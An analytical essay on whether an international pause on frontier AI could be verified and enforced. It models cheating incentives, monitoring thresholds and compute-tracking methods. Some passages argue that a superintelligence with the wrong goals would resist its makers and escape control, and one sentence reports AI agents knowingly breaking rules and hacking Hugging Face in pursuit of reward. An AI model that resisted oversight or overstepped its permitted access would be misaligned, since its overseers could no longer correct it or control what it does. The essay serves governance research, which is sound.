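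There is less evidence about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. They concluded that year that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. American leaders have since talked more openly about winning.

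In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers how these beliefs would affect a modest deal in which the United States and China warn each other about large training runs. If both expect a lead to be temporary, each gains from the warning. If a lead would last, the country that is behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to accept it. Daley thinks such a deal is most plausible when neither country is sure that a lead would last. However, a new model or a surprising test result could quickly change what governments believe.

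A state may also cheat out of fear. If it thinks its rival has a hidden project and that a lead might be decisive, complying could leave it with S, the worst of the four outcomes. It could then start its own hidden project without expecting to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way, because each side sees the other preparing and concludes that restraint is impossible.

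## How likely must detection be before cheating stops paying?

In the simplest theory of repeated games, the fear of losing future cooperation is enough to keep states honest. Two states face the same choice every year. Each complies until the other cheats, and after that it never cooperates again. A state that cheats gets T for one year and R in every later year, while a state that complies gets C every year. If d is again the value today of one unit of payoff received a period later, with a period now lasting a year, cheating does not pay when

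d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The condition is the same as in the tariff example with a punishment that never ends. Gan's model of an AI agreement uses payoffs of 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for R, so the fraction (T − C) / (T − R) is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. Cheating would be worthwhile only if a government valued next year less than about a third as much as this year.

The threat can deter cheating even when detection is slow. If the cheater enjoys T for n years before the other side finds out, the condition for deterrence becomes dⁿ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R). With d at 0.95, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for 23 years or more. Britain and the United States had good evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme after 14 years. The United States did not need such a threat to keep the ozone treaty, because on the EPA's estimates it would have been worse off cheating.

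### When one success ends the game

The threat to stop cooperating deters cheating only if the other side can still carry it out in later years. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage by cheating would get T in every later year instead of C. Since T is larger, cheating would pay however much the state cared about the future. If a secret attempt can also fail and leave both sides racing permanently, cheating pays when the chance of success is above (C − R) / (T − R). With the same payoffs, that threshold is 68 percent, whatever the value of d.

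Patience can also make peace harder to sustain. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models two countries that repeatedly compete over a resource. Each buys weapons, and then the two either divide the resource or fight over it. If neither can eliminate the other, patient countries can live in peace without weapons. But if the winner of a war can sometimes eliminate the loser for good, at a fixed cost, more patience makes unarmed peace harder to sustain, and for extremely patient countries heavy arming and war become unavoidable. The winner bears the cost once and keeps the resource, so a country that cares more about the future has more reason to fight. If the loser eventually recovers, the model produces cycles of peace and war instead.

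In that model, both countries can see each other's weapons and their diplomats never miss a deal that both would prefer, so secrecy and clumsy negotiation do not cause the result. It models open war and does not estimate how likely an AI breakout is to succeed, but the logic applies to any prize that the winner keeps. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a state which breaks a treaty mostly has to fear that other countries may trade and cooperate with it less. A state that had outgrown the rest of the world with superintelligence would have little reason to fear losing that trade and cooperation.

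### A game with monitoring

An AI agreement therefore has to catch a breakout before it succeeds. Gan asks how likely that has to be, in a game between a leading country and a follower:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
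4. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal it within the response window. The other country can then restart its own programme, which leads to a race.
5. If the monitoring reveals nothing in time, the breakout succeeds.

Each country's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it has if it survives, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither develops AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

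| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C**: both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **T**: it alone breaks out | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **R**: both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **S**: it waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. They also make the threat to restart believable, because a country that discovers its rival's secret project gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. This could change if racing became dangerous enough.

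### How much monitoring deters a breakout?

Let q be the chance that the rival finds out in time. A country that secretly advances gets R with probability q and T otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

This is the same fraction, about 0.32, as in the repeated game, where it was the minimum weight a state had to give next year. Here it is the minimum chance of detection that deters cheating. A chance of about one in three is enough because getting caught lowers a state's payoff by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0, while a successful breakout raises it by only 0.7.

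Gan measures monitoring by m, the number of findings per month that it would produce, on average, if a country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding in a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so the condition becomes

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of this fraction is 0.383 with the baseline payoffs. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.032. Monitoring that would take 31 months on average to notice a secret project is therefore enough to deter one that needs only 12 months to succeed.

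The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. If u is what each pays per unit of m, neither will accept the agreement unless it is at least as good as racing:

m ≤ (C − R) / u

When u is 27, the limit is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, deterrence reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of what it gains from cooperating. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and if the window is below 6.9 months, monitoring reduces the payoff by more than cooperation adds. Gan calls this 6.9-month threshold the critical window.

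### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the baseline case, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This contribution shrinks to almost nothing as the gap closes, so near the end the follower relies on its own, much slower research.

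While both countries comply, neither becomes more capable and the gap stays the same, but installed compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so a secret project's research goes twice as fast for each year its start is delayed. A project launched late in the pause therefore covers the same distance in less time than one launched early.

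| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout stays at 32 percent throughout, but inspectors have less and less time to reach it. That time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer agree to a pause, although the pause in Plan A lasts five years. By month 24, enough monitoring would still deter both countries, but each would get a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from a race.

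That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would be left that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

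The window shrinks this quickly only if the secret project's compute grows as fast as everyone else's. That would happen if a government secretly used its declared data centres or could keep adding to a hidden stock of chips. If inspectors tracked all newly made chips, the hidden stock would stay about the same size, and the window would shrink much more slowly or not at all. Against a hidden project, tracing new chips might therefore help the agreement as much as inspecting data centres more often.

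Twelve months also looks short beside the decade or more that a hidden Chinese project would need under Plan A's estimate. The model counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen position, while Plan A's estimate is the time needed to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Compute is not the main reason for the difference, because the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would give, and Plan A assumes that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of the world's chips.

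Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But the leader resumes work on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The payoffs make sense only if the follower can turn its temporary lead into lasting control before then.

### Rivals of equal strength

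A follower has to catch up before it can win, which gives the leader time to respond. If two countries are equally capable and both believe that any lead is decisive, a secret advance succeeds as soon as it begins. The other country then has no time to respond, so no finite amount of monitoring can raise the chance of detecting the advance in time to 32 percent.

If a lead must reach a certain length to be decisive, equals have some time to respond. Gan measures this length in months of progress at full speed:

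- If six months is decisive, the countries cannot support a pause even at the start, because the window is already below the critical 6.9 months.
- If it takes 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4.
- If it takes 18 months, the pause can last until month 22.8.

The problem is milder for rivals that are close but not tied. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. It does not depend on the leader's ideas, so its progress does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries would not pay for that much at the baseline cost, but they would if monitoring cost half as much.

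If the leader expects to win 55 percent of control in a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. The agreement therefore breaks down sooner when the rivals are close in compute, but a follower that expects to do badly in a race is also harder to deter.

### What if control were worth more?

In the baseline, control is worth four times as much as survival without it. A government that expected lasting dominance might value control much more, so we can put a larger number into the same formulas. The calculations in this section are not Gan's.

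If control is worth 20 instead of 4, T rises to 16.0, C to 9.7 and R to 5.8. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then 6.3 / 10.2, or about 62 percent. The needed chance rises to 68 percent if control is worth 100, and it never exceeds 70 percent, however much control is worth.

The required chance of detection levels off as control becomes more valuable, because the loss from getting caught grows along with the gain from cheating. When control is extremely valuable, each additional 100 units of it add about 80 to the payoff from a successful breakout (T), 45 to the payoff from complying (C) and 30 to the payoff from a failed breakout (R). A successful breakout therefore gains 35 over complying and a failed one loses 15, so the chance of failure must be at least 35 / 50, or 70%. Raising the value of control to 20 would not make the agreement end sooner. Deterring a breakout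 would take 2.5 times as much monitoring, but each country would gain 3.9 from cooperating instead of 1.5, and could pay for the extra monitoring.

This result assumes that a country that gets caught always ends up in an ordinary race, with half of the control, as if it had never had a head start. If the rival's response restores the race only some of the time and the breakout otherwise succeeds, the chance of detection must be higher to make up for the failed responses.

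| Value of control | Response always works | Response works 80% of the time | Response works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 40% | 53% |
| 20 | 62% | 77% | Even certain detection does not deter |
| Extremely large | 70% | 88% | Even certain detection does not deter |

The table probably understates the problem because it assumes that the rival would still restart. A rival that expected its response to fail might choose not to restart, to save the cost.

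Penalties that leave the lead in place, such as trade sanctions, have no ceiling of this kind. Even when detection is certain, they must match the temptation, which is 0.7 when control is worth 4, 6.3 when it is worth 20 and 34.3 when it is worth 100. Cutting off trade might offset a temptation of 0.7, but it is hard to imagine any sanction that would offset 34.3.

Whether a response to cheating works may depend on how the agreement is designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares tamper-resistant hardware that only verifies what AI chips have been doing with hardware that also stops them from breaking the rules. If the hardware enforces the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could build up a lead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. With hardware that only verifies, the rival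 could respond at once.

The exception is a breach that does irreversible damage before anyone can respond, which might mean within hours if verification is nearly continuous. The 2025 report does not consider such a breach plausible at present. I find the argument convincing for chips that the hardware covers, but a hidden stock of ordinary chips would produce no such warning.

### Deterring a state is easier than stopping a breakout

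When the chance of detection is 32 percent, a breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Deterrence means only that a government that correctly weighs its chances would rather not try. A government might try anyway if it thought its project was better hidden than it was, or if it feared that its rival already had a hidden project. A military agency might also act without telling its political leaders.

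Gan gives a separate condition for keeping the chance that a breakout succeeds no higher than a chosen level p, which is that m must be at least ln(1/p) divided by the window. To keep that chance at 10 percent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to find a secret project in about five months on average, instead of 31. At the baseline cost, this would take 5.2 from each country, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 to each. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout attempted on the first day would succeed about half the time.

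Monitoring would have to be about 3.5 times cheaper before both countries would pay for the 10 percent standard. A treaty could therefore meet the economic test for deterrence and still protect poorly against a government that misjudged its odds.

### What earlier race models assumed

Earlier models of AI races have no agreement to break, and some suggest that knowing more about a rival is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, and each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score always wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

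Suppose two teams would each dislike losing as much as a disaster, and capability ranges from 0 to 2. The formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, a 33 percent risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if both know both capabilities. Teams cut corners to stay ahead when they see that a rival is close.

This doesn't count against monitoring an agreement, because the teams have promised each other nothing and learn only how close the race is. In Gan's game, a country learns in time to respond that its rival has broken a promise. But inspectors checking for cheating would also learn how far each country had got, and that knowledge could make a later race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

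*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Decisiveness is how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. With decisiveness at 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and at 60 it wins almost always. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. At lower levels it makes the race safer, because countries that see a wide gap compete less.

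Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. The researchers think the Americans might have taken fewer risks if the Soviet Union had proved the lead it claimed, because a country that can see it is far behind has less reason to race.

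Gan's game takes the high-decisiveness view by assuming that a breakout not noticed in time always brings full control. If such a breakout instead wins control only some of the time and otherwise loses it to the rival, cheating is tempting under the baseline payoffs only when the chance of winning is above 78 percent. If control is worth 20, that threshold falls to 61 percent.

*The IAEA Solution* suggests that states could reward restraint instead of threatening a race. In its model, the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is of a certain size. Gan's model also suggests that small gaps make cooperation harder, because close rivals have less time to respond.

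### How far to trust the numbers

The 32 percent and the 18.9 months come from one working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked the output himself. The deterrence condition takes a few lines to derive, and the payoffs and the results for equal countries are easy to recalculate by hand. The follower's catch-up times are harder to check because they come from a simulation. They also rest on an assumption from the AI Futures Project that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up.

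The values assigned to survival and control are illustrative, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide them. The cost of monitoring is also assumed, and it affects the end date more than almost anything else in the model. The model's comparisons are therefore more reliable than its dates. For example, deterrence takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, whatever the payoffs, as long as cheating is tempting and a timely response works.

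The game also covers only one round of decisions. Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would also lose later agreements. False alarms could make cooperation harder. Every finding in the game is true and public, but real inspectors will sometimes mistake an ordinary computing job for a secret training run. If that happened once in 100 months on average, the chance of at least one false alarm during a 36-month pause would be 30 percent. The game allows only two responses to a finding, which are doing nothing and restarting the race.

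## Is there still a temptation if the winner cannot control its AI?

In Gan's model, a country that breaks out alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise gains full control of the future. Some AI safety researchers put the chance far higher, because they expect a superintelligent system to escape its makers' control and kill everyone. If they are right, nobody wins by breaking out to superintelligence, and a government that understood this would have no reason to try.

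### Why the prize might not exist

Nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents. Scher calls superintelligence "self-destructive" by contrast, because a system with the wrong goals would kill its builders too. He compares continued AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, since nobody knows how capable an AI can become before its makers lose control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose preamble warns that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". One note compares the danger of a single superintelligence, built by a state outside the treaty, to that of a mass exchange of thermonuclear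 weapons.

The expectation that control would fail is based on how developers train AI. They reward a system for doing what they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more power and without interference, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist its makers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that some AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is weaker evidence about superintelligence than about present systems, and Rendall and his co-authors call the outcome uncertain.

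Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing already implies a serious danger of losing control, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that made it. And superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities jumped too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave engineers very little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI that rapidly improves itself. Anyone who doubts that AI will improve that fast has less reason to worry about losing control, but also less reason to expect a large advantage from a breakout.

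Katzke and Futerman think that even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could ruin the state that built it, because the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country and could stage a coup. This risk should worry a democracy, but it may not worry a ruler who expects to be in charge of the AI.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a question of trust

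If breaking out is worse than complying, the two states are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma but in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 when both comply (C), 2 for breaking out alone (T), 1 when both race (R) and 0 for complying while the rival breaks out (S). Each state now wants to comply if it expects its rival to comply, but still wants to race if it expects its rival to race, because racing is better than letting the rival win. Mutual compliance and mutual racing are both stable, and the states reach mutual compliance only if each trusts the other enough.

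With these payoffs, a side needs very little trust in its rival for complying to be the better choice. If x is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 10x and advancing is worth 2x + (1 − x), so complying is better when x is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and that an agreement would hardly need enforcement.

The draft treaty is based on an even greater fear but leads to the opposite conclusion. It would ban large training runs and put every cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, under international monitoring. It also provides for "Protective Actions" and would deny AI chips to states that don't join. These terms make sense only if some governments might not share the drafters' fear.

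Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of losing control. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction. The United States goes ahead because 10 percent is less than 20. By this reasoning, a state holds back only if it thinks it is more likely to lose control of its own system than its rival is to build one.

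Their argument also assumes that states want to survive but not to dominate. A government that wanted to dominate would accept more risk.

### How dangerous would a breakout have to be?

Gan's formulas can be used to calculate how likely a catastrophe must be to remove the temptation to cheat, although he does not calculate the thresholds himself. With his baseline values, the payoff from a lone breakout is T = 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Complying is worth 2.5. The two are equal when p is 34 percent, so above that a breakout is worth less than complying even if nobody detects it.

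| Value of survival | Value of control | Chance of catastrophe above which a breakout stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | Extremely large | 55% |
| 20 | 4 | 15% |

The threshold stops rising at 55 percent because a state that complies already has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control. If control is all that matters, that is worth as much as a 45 percent chance of full control. The model also assumes that a race is at least as dangerous as a lone breakout, so the thresholds of 50 and 55 percent apply only if the risk from a race is higher than the baseline's 40 percent.

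The last row matters more for the argument about self-destruction. A government with Gan's baseline values cares more about control than about survival, so it would readily risk its existence. If survival is worth 20, the threshold falls to 15 percent, so Gan's assumed risk of 20 percent is enough to remove the temptation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, approach the question from the other side. They fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. For two equal rivals in a contest where the winner takes everything, and with little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three results:

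- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

The 15 percent is a judgement based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

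### Why a government might try anyway

A risk of 15 percent would leave the temptation in place under Gan's baseline values. The argument that a breakout is suicidal therefore persuades only governments that value survival far more than control or think disaster is much more likely than most researchers do. Roussel and colleagues report that forecasts of human extinction from AI often have medians of around 5 percent.

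A government may also accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general but trust its own engineers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more capable systems. The signatories may have trusted their own precautions or feared that less careful rivals would build such systems first. Some supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so a government could persuade itself that getting ahead would make its AI safer.

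Differing estimates of the risk are a serious problem for any agreement that relies on fear. If one government puts the risk of losing control of its AI at 60 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, the second is the one that will cheat, and its estimate may be the wrong one.

A breakout might also stop short of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that less capable or more specialised AI could be enough for a decisive advantage. Stopping early could appeal to a government because it would lower the risk. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed run to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. He assumes that three quarters of the danger, measured as accumulated hazard, comes in the second half of the run. A project that stopped halfway would therefore have faced a risk of about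 29 percent, below the 34 percent threshold, though it would face further risk for as long as it kept using the system.

The limits in the draft treaty are far below superintelligence because its drafters do not know where the danger begins. A state could therefore break such a treaty with a system it could still control.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that gradual improvement gives rivals time to catch up or intervene, so an AI weak enough to control would be too weak to be decisive. That may be true of an open race, but it is less convincing for a secret project. There is still a temptation to cheat if some level of AI is both controllable and strong enough to win.

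### When a race is too dangerous to restart

Danger also affects the state that discovers a breach, because its threat to restart is believable only if racing is better for it than waiting. The next table applies Gan's formulas to different levels of risk. The payoff for mutual compliance, C, is 2.5 in every row.

| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | T | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
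| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Cheating tempts, and the rival would restart |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A state complies if it trusts its rival |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Cheating tempts, and the rival would not restart |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Each state complies whatever the other does |

The second row is a trust dilemma, but complying requires much more confidence in the rival than in Katzke and Futerman's example. It is the better choice only if the rival has at least a two-in-three chance of complying, compared with one in nine in their example.

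The third row is the most dangerous for an agreement. A lone breakout is still attractive, but the rival would rather accept defeat than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Monitoring cannot deter cheating in that case, because the cheater knows that the rival will not restart. If a lone breakout carries a risk of 20 percent, the threat to restart stops being credible once the risk from a race exceeds about 53 percent.

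Gan finds this problem when he replaces the baseline risks with those from his simulation. Racing from the start of the pause then carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so nothing deters the follower in the first months. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The shrinking response window then ends the agreement at month 10.4, so it works for only about four months.

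An agreement can still be short-lived when the technology is safer. In Gan's low-risk case, a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, and the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day. But the countries have less to gain from avoiding a race, so they will pay less for monitoring. The agreement holds for only 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost.

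Disagreement about the stakes can also tempt a country to cheat. Suppose one country values survival at 20 and its rival values it at 1, with Gan's baseline risks. If the rival cheats, the first country gets 15.8 by waiting and 12.4 by racing, so it waits. The rival can expect this, and it gets 3.2 by cheating instead of 2.5 by complying. The country that is more afraid of AI is therefore easier to cheat, unless it can respond in some way other than racing.

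### What do officials believe?

American presidents have taken different positions on the risks of AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the government. The following month 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues read these steps as a sign that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to a New York Times article that Rendall and colleagues cite, he wrote in September 2026 that America was leading China "and all others", and said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

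The evidence on China is mostly about its actions. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Xi's call at the Shenzhen summit to keep AI under human control suggests some concern, though it may have been mainly about weapons. China could also be holding back because it doubts superintelligence is possible, or would rather spend the money on using AI in its economy.

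In a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Voters can push a government towards an agreement, but they would not know about a secret project.

Rendall and his co-authors think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. A government that does so will neither fear losing control of a superintelligence nor expect one to bring it dominance. It could still be tempted by weaker AI that its engineers say they can control.

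## Could a secret breach be found and answered in time?

A government that fears superintelligence may still be tempted to break an AI agreement, so its rivals need to find a secret project in time to respond. Stations in Hawaii and East Asia detected illegally produced CFC-11 because the gas escaped into the air. A hidden training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to look for chips, buildings, electricity use and people.

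### What can inspectors watch?

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with compute. The UN's scientific advisers note in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that advanced AI needs compute and that governments can control where the hardware goes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, checking what the chips there are doing, and finding any chips elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

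New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track every chip from the factory, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Inspectors would also have to check the chips for tampering. In *Part III* of their study of tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest closely testing about one finished device in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000, the chance would be 99 percent.

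Checking declared data centres is harder, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that owners declare what they run. Inspectors would check that the declared jobs ran as described and that the chips did nothing else. Devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, and power meters could show how hard the chips worked. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80 percent of the electricity, inspectors would ask about the rest. They could also rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

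*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design for the network devices. The devices would provide evidence of the jobs a cluster ran, but someone else would have to decide whether each job was allowed. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that monitoring can begin before rival governments agree on a chip design they both trust.

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, interview staff or use their own spies. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on people. The table combines their ratings with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

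| Method | How ready is it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | Available now, if states allow access | Covers only the sites that inspectors know about |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Nearly ready, with strong precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | In use already, and needs no permission | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
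| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips or an added processor | A state that broke the security could fake the location |
| Devices that record network traffic | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware | Technical and security problems remain |
| Power meters and other sensors | Needs development | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but not at the strength required | States may distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |

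Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though one kind of tamper-resistant device could be ready for testing in less than two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, sounds more optimistic. It concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment.

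Scher and Thiergart also think governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough access can often replace missing technology. But access is what rival states are most reluctant to give because, as Coe and Vaynman found in their study of arms control, inspectors who can see cheating can also see a state's weaknesses. So the methods available now are among the hardest to negotiate, and methods that would better protect secrets are still being developed.

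### Where is detection weakest?

Large data centres are visible from space because they need large cooling systems. In one test, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of that size if nobody was hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

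There are also far more small sites to check. The same paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state was actively hiding it. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They could also combine satellite images with other evidence, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends.

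How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years, though a violator that passed a limit would still be far from a breakout.

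Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, which makes a breach harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

Research that makes training more efficient is even harder to observe, because it can be done in an ordinary office with far fewer chips than a full training run. It also makes limits on compute go out of date. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold. After a similar fall, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips could be done with about 14 in the same time. The fall may be slower for more advanced models, and an agreement that restricted research would slow it further.

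*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research. They include searching for covert projects, monitoring organisations that have declared risky work, and checking how declared chips are used. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so they are candidates for testing. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work.

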